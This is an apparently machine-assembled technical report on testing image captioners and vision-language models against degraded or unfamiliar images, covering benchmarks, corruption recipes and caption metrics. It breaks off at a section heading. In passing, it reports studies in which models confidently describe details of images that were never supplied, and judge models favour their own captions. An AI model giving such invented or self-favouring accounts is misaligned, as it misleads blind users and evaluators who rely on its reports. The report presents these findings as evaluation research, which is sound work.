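# Robustness of Image Captioning Models to Compression, Noise and Unfamiliar Images

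## Image captioning models and the images they meet in use

An image captioning model takes an image and writes a description of it, from a short sentence to a paragraph. Researchers built the early models only for this task. General vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, now do most captioning and write captions on request. In this report, "captioner" means either kind of model. A captioner is robust to the extent that its captions stay accurate on images that are lower in quality or more unusual than those in its training data.

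Blind people use captions in place of pictures. On the web, these captions are often alt text, a description in the page's code that screen-reading software speaks aloud. Search systems also match typed queries against captions. Different uses call for different captions. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, point out that an accessibility caption has to replace the image, while a caption in a news article usually adds to it. Most of the research they surveyed aims to produce captions that replace the image. Errors do the most harm in this use, because a reader who cannot see the picture has little chance of catching them.

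Developers now also use captions on a large scale to train other models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes training one VLM to rewrite the text that accompanied web images, then using the rewritten captions to train the next VLM. For part of the data, the team replaced sparse alt text with longer machine-written descriptions. It also removed duplicates by comparing the rewritten captions, not the images. A wrong caption of a bad photograph can therefore become training data for the next model, and two different pictures with the same vague caption could be treated as duplicates.

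### From pixels to a sentence

Qwen3-VL has the usual design, with a vision encoder, a small "merger" network and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through many layers that mix information between them, so the vector for a patch of fur comes to include information about the animal around it. The merger compresses every two-by-two block of these vectors into one. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 vectors, each representing a square 32 pixels wide.

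Those vectors go into the language model's input alongside the words of the prompt. The model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector called an embedding. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the language model in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL receives the image vectors just as it receives the embedding of any other token. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model. The newer Qwen3.5 models still insert visual tokens into the stream of text tokens, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

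The language model acts as the decoder, the part that writes. At each step it computes

p(next token | image, prompt, tokens written so far)

for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the caption and repeats until it picks a marker for the end. The probabilities always add up to one, so some word comes out whatever the image looks like. A badly blurred photograph also yields exactly as many vectors as a sharp one of the same size, and nothing in their format marks them as unreliable. A model can learn to write that a picture is too blurry to describe, but its training has to teach it that.

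### When the picture gives the decoder little to go on

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added increasing amounts of random noise to a picture of a black banana among other colourful fruit and tracked the probability of each colour word. As the noise increased, "black" became less likely, and the usual banana colours, "yellow" and "green", overtook it. Noise in the image doesn't damage the language model's grammar or its knowledge of which words go together, so the caption stays fluent, but with less visual evidence the model falls back on the usual colour of bananas. Researchers call this pull towards the usual wording the language prior.

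The same thing happens with whole objects. When Leng and colleagues distorted photographs, the 2023 models they tested more often invented objects that are common in the training data, and objects that tend to appear alongside something in the picture, such as those usually found with a dining table.

A captioning model's language prior can override the image's content even when the image is clean. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) show a model that wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. To trace the error, they used two simpler models. One used the image alone and predicted the objects bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, and its top prediction was "fork".

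Newer models still have this problem. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs a sentence with a blank, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and an image in which the women play soccer while some men play volleyball. A VLM may fill in "volleyball". Fang and colleagues then asked the models simple questions about the cases where they had guessed wrong from the text alone and still answered wrong after seeing the image. In those cases, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, correctly confirmed that the right thing was in the picture 93% of the time. It rejected the misleading alternative only 16% of the time, compared with 60% in the cases where the image had corrected its guess. So a model can detect the evidence and still write the wrong word, even when the image is not degraded.

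*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report that they cannot tell, by adding an "unknown" option to questions about images. Under heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%, which is encouraging, but LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B never chose it. With three quarters of the image blacked out, no model chose it more than 9% of the time. That low rate is partly defensible, because the remaining quarter may be enough to answer an easy question. With no image at all, six of the seven models never chose "unknown" and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time, which is harder to defend. An ordinary request for a caption does not offer an explicit "unknown" option.

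*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour in commercial models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When asked about images that had not been supplied, the models on average described details of the missing image, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time. This figure does not estimate how models handle a blurry photograph, because a missing image is an extreme case and each question implied that an image was present. The test does match one ordinary situation, in which an image fails to upload and nobody notices.

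*Enhancing Visual Reliance in Text Generation* (2025) reports that as a model generates more text, its probabilities for the next word drift towards what they would be without the image. If so, the end of a paragraph-long caption is probably less reliable than its opening.

### How the designs changed

Early neural captioners divided the work in the same way but used different components. Show and Tell, according to the survey *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025), encoded the whole image as one vector and generated the caption from it; Show, Attend and Tell let the decoder focus on different regions for different words. By 2018 strong systems used an object detector to propose regions and a recurrent network to write captions from them. The detectors seem to have helped, since in Rohrbach and colleagues' comparison the detector-based Neural Baby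 Talk mentioned an absent object in 7.4% of its captions, against 17.7% for LRCN, an older design without a detector. BLIP (2022) moved the field to large-scale training on pairs of images and texts. BLIP-2 then connected a vision encoder to a large language model, and its instruction-tuned successors made captioning one of many tasks a user could request. Robustness research lags behind these developments, so many published figures describe models some generations older than the ones people now use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), for example, still worked with BLIP-2 in *VisMoDAI*, a tool for inspecting captions of degraded images.

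### COCO Captions

Researchers have tested nearly all of these systems on COCO Captions, a set of everyday photographs captioned by paid online workers. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) released it with a scoring service in *Microsoft COCO Captions*. The photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The collectors searched it for pairs drawn from 80 object categories, and for various types of scene, to find images of several objects together in their natural surroundings. Each image in the standard set has five captions by different people, and 5,000 of the test images have 40. The whole collection has just over a million captions.

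The workers' instructions were to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, leave out unimportant details, avoid guessing at what happened before or after, and not give people proper names. One of the resulting captions shown in the paper is "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building." This caption would not help a passenger who wants to know which bus it is.

COCO became the usual test largely because it made results comparable. Captioning papers had used different scores, and different implementations of the same score. Chen and colleagues' server computed all the common scores with a single implementation, including CIDEr, which rewards word sequences shared with the human captions. It also kept the test captions private so that nobody could tune a model to them. Researchers also settled on a split they could score on their own machines, which *Image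 Captioning with Object Detection and Localization* (2017) describes as commonly adopted. The split uses 5,000 of 123,287 images for validation, 5,000 for testing and the rest for training. The total matches COCO's original training and validation sets, whose captions are public. By 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues were calling COCO the standard captioning benchmark.

Researchers who test robustness inherited the COCO dataset. Someone chose to take, keep and upload each of its photographs, so presumably few are very dark or miss their subject altogether. The photographs are also familiar to the models. Leng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most vision-language training sets drew mainly on COCO and shared its uneven object counts. COCO is therefore a good starting point for testing how blur affects captions of familiar scenes, but a poor way to find out how a captioner handles unfamiliar ones.

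### Worse pictures and stranger pictures

Both of those questions concern distribution shift. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) defines this broadly as a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

Corruptions such as noise, motion blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression degrade an image without changing the scene it shows. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which BLIP described a tabby kitten as a woman or a dog after they added noise, blur or pixelation to the photograph. The unchanged scene makes testing easier, because the human captions of the original still apply as long as a person can make out the scene, and each image serves as its own control.

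A photograph can be flawless but still unfamiliar, because its subject, style or combination of objects is rare in the training data. Rohrbach and colleagues tested a mild case of this within COCO, using a split in which the pairs of objects in the test captions never occur together in the training captions. Compared with the standard split, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown, a strong captioner, and from 15.4% to 21.3% for a simpler one. The two splits contain different test images, so some of the rise could come from harder pictures. Nearly all tests of unfamiliar content have this weakness, since a strange photograph has no familiar version to compare it with.

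The rest of this report does not cover deliberate attacks, in which someone computes a change to the pixels to cause an error.

In use, corruption and unfamiliar content often occur together. A shaky close-up of a medicine packet is blurred and also unlike most images in COCO. If the caption is wrong, a tester cannot tell from that picture alone whether the blur or the unfamiliar content caused the error. To find out, the tester needs a sharp photograph of the packet and a blurred photograph of something ordinary.

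### Robust and accurate are different things

Researchers use "robustness" in two ways. In one, a model is robust if it does well on corrupted images. Wang and colleagues adopt a definition of this kind from image classification, where robustness is defined as the probability that a model's output is correct on a corrupted image, averaged over corruptions according to how often each occurs in the world. Captions have no single right answer, so in practice an average caption score replaces this probability. The real frequencies are hard to know, and testers commonly give every corruption equal weight.

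Qiu and colleagues instead measure robustness by the relative drop in score, which is the difference between the scores on clean and degraded images divided by the clean score. For example, if captioner A scores 120 on clean images and 90 on blurred ones, and captioner B scores 80 and 72 (invented numbers), A loses 25% and B only 10%, so B is more robust by this measure. But A still writes better captions for blurred images, so it is the better choice for them. A program that gave every image the same caption would have a relative drop of zero. The relative drop is more useful for measuring the effect of degradation, but it should be reported with the scores themselves.

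A small drop in accuracy can also mean that the test required little information from the image. Lan and colleagues deleted 75% of the image vectors before they reached the language model, and LLaVA-1.5-7B and the small Qwen3 model lost only about 3% of their accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. This was partly because the remaining vectors had already mixed in information from their neighbours, so the researchers also blacked out exactly the object's pixels in the images themselves. Qwen3-VL-8B answered that the object was present 99% of the time on the intact images and 94% of the time on the altered ones. The black shape preserved the object's outline, and covering the whole rectangle around the object lowered the figure to 84%.

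## Choosing and producing the degraded test images

Testers usually make bad pictures out of good ones, because they then know what each bad picture shows. The work runs in this order:

1. List the conditions that pictures will meet in use, from the scene and the camera to the software that passes the file to the model.
2. Collect clean images that people have already captioned.
3. Make degraded copies of each image, and keep every copy linked to its original.
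4. Fix the severity levels and record the exact settings.
5. Ask people who have not seen the originals to caption a sample of the copies.

The conditions to test depend on the product. An app for blind users will receive dim, shaky photographs, some with a finger over the lens. A service that writes alt text for a shop's website will mostly receive sharp pictures that several programs have shrunk and compressed, so its developer would learn very little from a test with fog and snow.

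### Why each copy needs its original

With clean and blurred versions of the same pictures, a tester can subtract the two scores image by image, and most of the variation in how hard the scenes are to caption cancels out. Suppose that the scores of single images have a standard deviation s on both versions, and a correlation r between the versions. Over n images, the variance of the average difference is

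2s²(1 − r) / n

If the clean and degraded images come from two unrelated sets of n pictures, the variance of the difference in mean score is 2s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores in each set. A paired test uses clean and degraded versions of the same pictures. If the correlation r between the paired scores is 0.8, it reaches the same precision with a fifth of the images.

Pairing also exposes changes that cancel out in an average. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, asked open VLMs multiple-choice questions about clean and degraded images. On MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, the mildest corruptions turned 1.8% of answers from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right. The net loss was only about 0.7 points, although nearly 3% of the answers changed. They also derived the random seed for each copy from the image's position in the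 set, so every model received the same noise.

The comparison is fair only if the original captions or answers are still true of the altered copy. Mirroring a picture swaps left and right, and inverting its colours turns a red bus cyan. Saxena and colleagues included both changes and kept the original answers. Colour inversion lowered the models' scores by an average of 10.1 points, but some of the answers marked wrong may have correctly described the altered picture.

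Fog or heavy blur can cause the same problem by hiding part of the scene. If the human captions mention a background dog that nobody can now make out, a captioner that leaves it out loses marks for an accurate caption. Qiu and colleagues, who also degraded text, used a sentence-similarity model to check whether each altered sentence kept its original meaning. If it didn't, they tried again up to 100 times, and discarded the sentence if every attempt failed. Their main text describes no equivalent check for images, where people are the obvious judges. The judges should not see the original image first, because knowing about the dog will help them find it in the degraded one.

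When nobody can caption a degraded copy, the only correct response is to report that the image is unreadable. Any detailed description is a guess, even if it matches the original. These copies are useful for measuring how often a captioner reports an unreadable image, but they belong in a separate set because including them in the main average rewards captioners that guess the most common scene.

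### ImageNet-C and the common recipe

Most corruption tests of captioners follow a recipe from image classification, in which a model only has to choose a label for a picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four families:

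- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images at five severities, which makes 75 degraded versions of the set. Where possible, they also varied the effect within a severity level, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from image to image. Qiu and colleagues used the same method for COCO captioning, keeping the five severities and adding speckle noise and a style-transfer effect, for 17 corruptions in all.

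Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. Testers can't enforce this restriction on a VLM whose developer keeps the training data private. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four other corruptions, one for each family, for tuning a model before the test.

### What a severity level means

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a wide range of severities, which they describe as running "from negligible to pulverizing". That range suits a benchmark that has to separate weak classifiers from strong ones. But level 3 isn't necessarily typical of real photographs, and they report no measurements of how strong each corruption is in real use.

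The same severity level can also be harsher for one corruption than for another. AlexNet, an early neural classifier, mislabelled 43.5% of the clean images. Its average error rate over the five severity levels was 56.5% for altered brightness, 60.7% for JPEG compression and 92.3% for impulse noise. Because a plain average over all 75 settings would mostly reflect the harsher ones, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided every model's errors by AlexNet's before averaging across corruptions.

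How bad an image looks is a poor predictor of how much it harms a current VLM's performance. Saxena and colleagues tested each corruption at three levels of their own choosing. The mildest glass blur lowered the MMBench scores of nine VLMs by an average of 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening lowered them by 1.6. Glass blur even did less harm at higher settings. The Qwen3-VL models lost 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points at the three levels, perhaps because heavier smoothing hides some of the scrambled pixels. Qiu and colleagues, however, found glass blur to be one of the two least harmful corruptions for older models that matched images with texts. The two studies differ in tasks and models as well as settings, but a result for "glass blur" in one test clearly can't be assumed to hold in another just because the corruption has the same name.

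Saxena and colleagues report that for about 30% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench, at least one increase in the corruption's strength reduced the harm. Many of these reversals could be due to chance, because the sample had only 869 questions and the researchers counted every reversal, however small.

The effect of a degradation also depends on image size. A blur with a radius of 5 pixels is obvious on a small web picture but slight on a photograph 4,000 pixels wide. If the model shrinks that photograph to 896 pixels wide, the radius becomes about 1 pixel. In the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones.

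A tester with access to real pictures can use them to set the degradation levels. A few hundred are enough to show how dark, small and heavily compressed the pictures usually are. The mild level can then match an ordinary picture, and the strong level can match the worst pictures that people can still describe.

Standard tests can also be harsher than real use. The survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the criticism that benchmarks like ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications, because they treat every corruption as new to the model even if it encounters the same one repeatedly. The criticism applies better to a fixed camera behind a scratched window, where the developer can adapt the model to that scratch, than to an app that receives photographs from thousands of different phones.

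### R-Bench: from the scene to the model

In *R-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined severity by human perception. At low strength, people can barely tell the copy from the original. At middle strength, the difference is plain, but people still understand the picture. At high strength, the degradation can mislead people about details such as the number of people or the objects in the background.

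The 33 corruptions cover seven steps that an image goes through before it reaches the model. The scores in this table range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over three tasks, using only degraded images.

| Step | Examples of corruption | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | moving subject, glare, darkness, obstacle | 0.578 | 0.625 |
| Camera | fogged lens, low resolution, covered lens, shake | 0.572 | 0.602 |
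| Conversion to digital | several kinds of noise, clock errors | 0.614 | 0.675 |
| Encoding | JPEG, JPEG2000, WebP, fewer colours | 0.656 | 0.663 |
| Transmission | blocks lost, repeated or swapped | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| Decoding | wrong saturation or brightness | 0.620 | 0.708 |
| Enhancement | oversharpening, denoising artefacts | 0.634 | 0.692 |

The clean pictures came from seven existing datasets, including COCO, and from a camera mounted on a small robot. Human reviewers and three automatic quality models removed pictures that already had visible faults. Software can add the faults of the last five steps to a finished file. Faults in the first two steps arise before the file exists, so the team photographed a scene with the robot, introduced the fault (for instance, by blocking the lens or shaking the camera) and immediately photographed the scene again. This takes much more work than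 using software, but it pairs each clean picture with one that has a real fault.

R-Bench has 1,485 question-answer pairs, split equally among multiple-choice questions, open questions and captioning tasks (495 each). The abstract gives twice that number, 2,970, probably because it counts the clean and degraded versions separately. Li and colleagues tested 20 models, four proprietary and 16 open, all from 2024 or earlier. For comparison, five people practised on examples of every corruption and then did the same tasks. The human baseline excludes the highest and lowest performers, leaving three people.

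Most models scored lowest on corruptions from the first two steps, which arise before or during capture. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training data included compressed and partly masked images but few real capture faults. But people also did worst on those two steps, so some of the difference probably comes from harder pictures or questions. GPT-4o trailed people most on decoding faults, by 0.088, and by only 0.030 on camera faults.

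A narrower version of the finding is better supported. Li and colleagues also grouped glare, darkness, obstacles in the scene or on the lens, and camera shake. On this group, GPT-4o scored 0.533 and people scored 0.629, a wider gap than for any of the seven steps. A test made entirely with software would probably miss some of this weakness, so even a small set of scenes photographed twice is worth adding.

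### What the flat caption scores mean

GPT-4o had the best overall result among the models. Its caption score fell by less than 6%, from 0.4235 at low corruption strength to 0.4200 at middle and 0.3997 at high. Either its captions are robust, or the score barely changes when corruption causes errors.

Several results give reason to doubt the score. The people in the study averaged only 0.425 on captions, against GPT-4o's 0.414, so even careful human captions receive less than half of the available marks. Across all tasks, the human scores were 0.671, 0.670 and 0.672 at the three strengths, although the highest strength was supposed to mislead people. Some weaker models didn't decline on captions. mPLUG-Owl3 scored 0.373 at every strength, and InstructBLIP rose from 0.328 to 0.356. GPT-4o fell further on multiple-choice questions than on captions, from 0.818 to 0.739.

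The pictures also seem to differ between distortion strengths. R-Bench's multiple-choice scores are all fractions with a denominator of 161, 164 or 170, and those numbers add up to 495, so each question apparently appears at only one strength. If the captioning tasks follow the same plan, each degraded picture has a clean version, but the high-strength pictures show different scenes from the low-strength ones. Seventeen of the 20 models scored lower on captions at high strength than at low, but they all described the same pictures, so a harder set of scenes at high strength could have lowered all their scores.

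These numbers therefore don't establish that GPT-4o's captions are robust. R-Bench's results by strength also omit caption scores for the clean images, so the total loss is unknown. A tester can avoid these problems by using the same pictures at every strength and reporting the clean score alongside the others. Scoring some captions against the wrong pictures also helps, because it shows how low the score goes. If mismatched captions earned 0.35 (an invented figure), GPT-4o's fall of 0.024 would be about a third of the usable range.

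### Mistakes in preparing the files

The order of operations can change the result a great deal, so the safest order is the one used in the product itself. JPEG discards detail within small blocks of pixels. If a tester compresses a photograph 4,000 pixels wide and then shrinks it to 1,000, each new pixel averages about 16 old ones and much of the damage disappears. If the tester shrinks it first, the damage stays at full strength, and each block covers four times as much of the picture's width. Sensor noise exists before the phone compresses the picture, so adding noise to a finished JPEG produces a crisp grain that few real files contain.

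If the starting images are already compressed, as COCO's JPEG photographs are, the "clean" score includes some loss and the measured drop comes out too small. Saving them again at high quality doesn't restore what the first compression removed. Shrinking large originals removes most of the old damage, and saving the results in a lossless format such as PNG prevents more. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noisy copies also have slight compression damage. A tester who does the same should save the clean images the same way, so that the images in each pair differ only in the intended degradation.

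Many VLMs shrink large images to a fixed size or pixel limit before encoding them, which can remove some of the corruption. A commercial service may do this without telling the user. When the tester shrinks an image to degrade it, models such as Qwen3-VL also produce fewer vectors from it. To test the loss of detail alone, the tester can shrink the image and then enlarge it to its original size.

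Saxena and colleagues found their largest losses on MMBench, between 26 and 34 points for every model, when they enlarged images by a factor of six. They suspect that interpolation, which fills in the new pixels, disturbs the patterns the encoder expects. But enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, and a loss this big could also mean that the program cropped the result or that the model's preprocessing shrank it badly. Their list of settings gives only the enlargement factor, so a tester would have to save the image exactly as it reaches the encoder and look at it to separate these causes.

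Most tests also apply one corruption at a time, whereas a photograph taken indoors at night may be dark, noisy, blurred and compressed. Even R-Bench, which models the whole chain, applies only one corruption per picture. Testing every combination is impractical, because 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, or 2,625 settings with five severities each. Testers also can't calculate the joint effect by adding the separate losses, since blur can smooth away noise, and darkness leaves less detail for compression to preserve. Single corruptions are still the best way to find causes, but a few combinations copied from real pictures, with the faults added in the order they arise, give a better estimate of how the captioner will perform in use.

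## Scoring captions and measuring the loss

The tester runs the captioner on every clean image and every degraded copy. A caption score measures how good each caption is, and a robustness measure compares the scores on clean and degraded images. Any fault in the caption score carries over into this comparison. For example, if the score hardly drops when a caption names the wrong animal, the measured loss will be small even if blur causes many such errors.

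### CIDEr

Most caption scores compare the model's caption with references, which are captions that people wrote for the same image. Berger and colleagues found 71 automatic scores in 314 papers, but five have dominated since 2015. One of the five is CIDEr, which is also among the scores Qiu and colleagues used in their robustness tests.

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how closely a caption matches what most people write about an image. Their method reduces each word to its stem, so "fishing" becomes "fish", and lists every sequence of one to four words in the caption and in each reference. A sequence of n words is an n-gram. Each n-gram k gets the weight

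(share of the caption's n-grams that are k) × log(N / Nₖ)

where N is the number of images in the test set and Nₖ is the number of images with k in at least one reference. A word like "a" appears in the references of nearly every image, so it counts for almost nothing. The weights of all n-grams of one length form a vector g, and the score for that length is the average cosine similarity between the caption c and its m references s₁ to sₘ:

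CIDErₙ(c) = (1/m) Σⱼ g(c)·g(sⱼ) / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(sⱼ)‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when the captions share no n-gram with nonzero weight. CIDEr is the unweighted average of the scores for n-grams of one, two, three and four words.

In an invented example, the only reference is "A dog asleep on a red sofa". One captioner wrongly writes "A cat asleep on a red sofa", and another correctly writes "A dog sleeps on the couch". The test set has 1,000 images. The word "a" occurs in the references of all of them, "on", "red" and "the" in those of 100, and each of the other words in those of 10. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are proportional to 0, 1 and 2. The single words in the reference therefore have the weights dog 2, asleep 2, on 1, red 1 and sofa 2. The squares of the weights add up to 14 for the reference and for each caption. The cat caption shares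 "asleep", "on", "red" and "sofa" with the reference, so its cosine is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/14 = 10/14. The dog caption shares only "dog" and "on", so its cosine is (4 + 1)/14 = 5/14. For longer sequences, we assume that all are equally rare, so only the number shared matters.

| Sequence length | "A cat asleep on a red sofa" | "A dog sleeps on the couch" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 10/14 = 0.71 | 5/14 = 0.36 |
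| 2 words | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1/√30 = 0.18 |
| 3 words | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 words | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0 |
| CIDEr | 0.62 | 0.13 |

The caption with the wrong animal scores more than four times as high. More references help. With a second one, "A dog sleeps on a couch", the averages become 0.34 for the cat caption and 0.37 for the dog caption, so the correct caption scores slightly higher. Vedantam and colleagues found that CIDEr's agreement with human judgments kept improving up to about 50 references per image, while COCO usually supplies five.

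CIDEr detects a wrong noun if everything else stays the same, since "A dog asleep on a red sofa" would score a perfect 1. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) tested this easy case in *CLIPScore*, using pairs of captions that differ in one noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CIDEr gave the true caption the higher score in 82.5% of pairs with one reference and 90.6% with four. Berger and colleagues ran a harder test, in which people had corrected captions written by models. CIDEr scored the corrected version higher only 54.3% of the time, barely better than chance, probably because a person who fixes an error may choose words that the references don't contain, as in the example.

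The COCO scoring service uses CIDEr-D, a variant that is harder to game. It drops the stemming, gives no extra credit for repeating a word more often than the reference does, and multiplies the result by 10. Papers usually multiply by another 100, so the maximum is 1,000 and a CIDEr of 107 is not a percentage. CIDEr-D also multiplies each comparison by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in word count between caption and reference. A caption 10 words longer than the reference keeps 25% of its score, and one 20 words longer keeps 0.4%. This matters for robustness testing because a bad picture may lead a captioner to write more or less, which changes its score even if every word is true.

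A tester who splits the results by subject or lighting should keep the word weights from the full test set. If 50 night photographs are scored as a separate set, "dark" becomes a common word and loses most of its weight.

### CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues designed CHAIR to count invented objects directly. It has two versions, one per object and one per caption:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

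CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

A program finds the objects in each caption by turning plurals into singulars and mapping synonyms to COCO's 80 object categories, so "player" counts as a person. It must also avoid counting "hot dog" as a dog. An object counts as present in the image if it appears in either COCO's object labels or one of the human captions. Using only one of these sources would count some true statements as inventions, because people leave out objects that are plainly there, and the labels include dining tables but not coffee tables.

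In one of their examples, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a picture with no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is false, so its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3, and the whole caption counts as a failure in CHAIRₛ. Another model left out the bench and made no error. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, and the accurate one scored 0.54.

Across individual captions, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of invented objects was only 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the model. Training the TopDown captioner to maximise CIDEr raised its score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%. A developer who tunes a captioner on degraded images and tracks only CIDEr could make it less accurate without noticing.

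CHAIR ignores colours, numbers, actions, written text and any object outside the 80 categories. It also favours captioners that mention few objects, since a caption like "a blurry photo" names none and so contains no false ones. For this reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports it together with recall, the share of the objects in the picture that the caption mentions. On degraded images, the two scores together distinguish a captioner that leaves out more objects (recall falls, CHAIR stays flat) from one that names a larger share of false objects (CHAIR rises).

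Researchers now run CHAIR on long captions too. The usual procedure, according to *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), is to ask the model to describe the image in detail and allow up to 512 new tokens. The per-caption score is hard to interpret for these captions because it depends on how many objects they mention. If each mention has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 10% of captions with two mentions contain an error, compared with about 40% of captions with ten. The per-object score, CHAIRᵢ, is 5% in both cases. A tester should therefore rely on CHAIRᵢ for long captions and keep the prompt and token limit the same for clean and degraded images.

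### CLIPScore and the degraded image

CIDEr and CHAIR need human captions or object labels, and unusual photographs often have neither. CLIPScore needs only the image. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web to give a picture and a text that belong together similar vectors. Hessel and colleagues defined the score as

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image vector, caption vector), 0)

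The cosines mostly lie between 0 and 0.4, so multiplying them by 2.5 stretches them to roughly 0 to 1. If references are available, a version called RefCLIPScore also takes into account the caption's similarity to the closest reference.

CLIPScore agreed with human ratings better than CIDEr on four of the five datasets that Berger and colleagues used, and about equally well on the fifth. It also scored the human correction higher in 80.8% of their pairs, compared with 54.3% for CIDEr. But the standard version shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a seven-by-seven grid of patches, which loses most of a label's small print. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) found that CLIPScore is poor at detecting fine-grained errors and handling negation. Its scores also vary with the size of the objects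 a caption mentions and how often it mentions them.

In a robustness test, the bigger problem is which image the scorer receives. If a tester scores the caption of a noisy photograph against that same photograph, the noise affects CLIP as well as the captioner, and the score combines both models' errors. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) reports that every CLIP image encoder tested classified small pictures less precisely as JPEG quality fell. In *BATCLIP* (2024), accuracy dropped noticeably for most corruptions even at severity 1. Both studies used CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so the size of these losses doesn't apply to ordinary photographs, though corruption probably lowers CLIP's accuracy on those too.

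The score can also rise as a picture gets worse. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) blended pictures with random noise and found that standard CLIP scored the noisier versions higher over part of the range. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work by Bao and colleagues showed that CLIP's image vectors move closer together as corruption gets stronger. If so, true and false captions of a badly degraded picture should get more similar scores.

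When every degraded copy has a clean original, testers can avoid this confound by scoring both captions against the clean image. To measure how large the confound would have been, they can score one human caption against both versions of the picture. Because the caption is the same, any change in score comes from the scorer. Photographs that were bad from the start have no clean original, so testers need reference captions or human judges for those.

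### Language-model judges

A tester can also ask a language model to score a caption or pick the better of two, giving it the references and often the image. Li and colleagues chose this method for R-Bench because metrics such as CIDEr can give a fuller answer a lower score. For captions of around 40 words, their judge checks how well the caption matches each scoring point in the human answer. They evaluate each sample five times and average the results to reduce the effect of the judge's randomness.

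The best evidence for VLM judges on long captions comes from *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), which compared automatic scores with 6,522 human choices between pairs of detailed captions written by 14 VLMs and by people. CLIPScore and most other scores designed for short captions failed. METEOR, an older score that matches words and their synonyms, agreed fairly well with people on single pairs but systematically favoured some models, so it ranked the models badly. A VLM judge with access to reference captions agreed with people best. An automated version of the benchmark compares a model with three baseline models on 600 samples, costs about $4 per test, and had a 94.3% correlation with the human ranking of models. Because that result comes from ranking different models, which can be far apart, it doesn't show that a judge can measure a small loss in one model's captions after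 mild blur.

Judges are probably too lenient on captions that are right except for one detail, though the evidence is indirect. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) removed the image that a judge model needed or replaced it with an unrelated one. In one case, the judge received a picture of elephants with an answer that depended on figures in a financial report. The judge's response mentioned that the picture was unrelated, then assessed only whether the answer was consistent with itself. A judge that can overlook a missing image can presumably also miss a wrong word on a label. Partial credit makes this worse. A caption with the right product and brand but the wrong variety of soup gets two details out of three, which looks like a decent mark, even though it could lead someone avoiding salt to choose the wrong tin.

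A judge model may also favour captions by certain models, including its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studies this in image captioning and gives an example of self-preference with captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the judge should come from a different family from the captioners, or two judges from different families should mark the same captions. The prompt should include the clean image, not reveal which caption came from the degraded copy, and require a list of specific errors before the mark.

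### Checking by people

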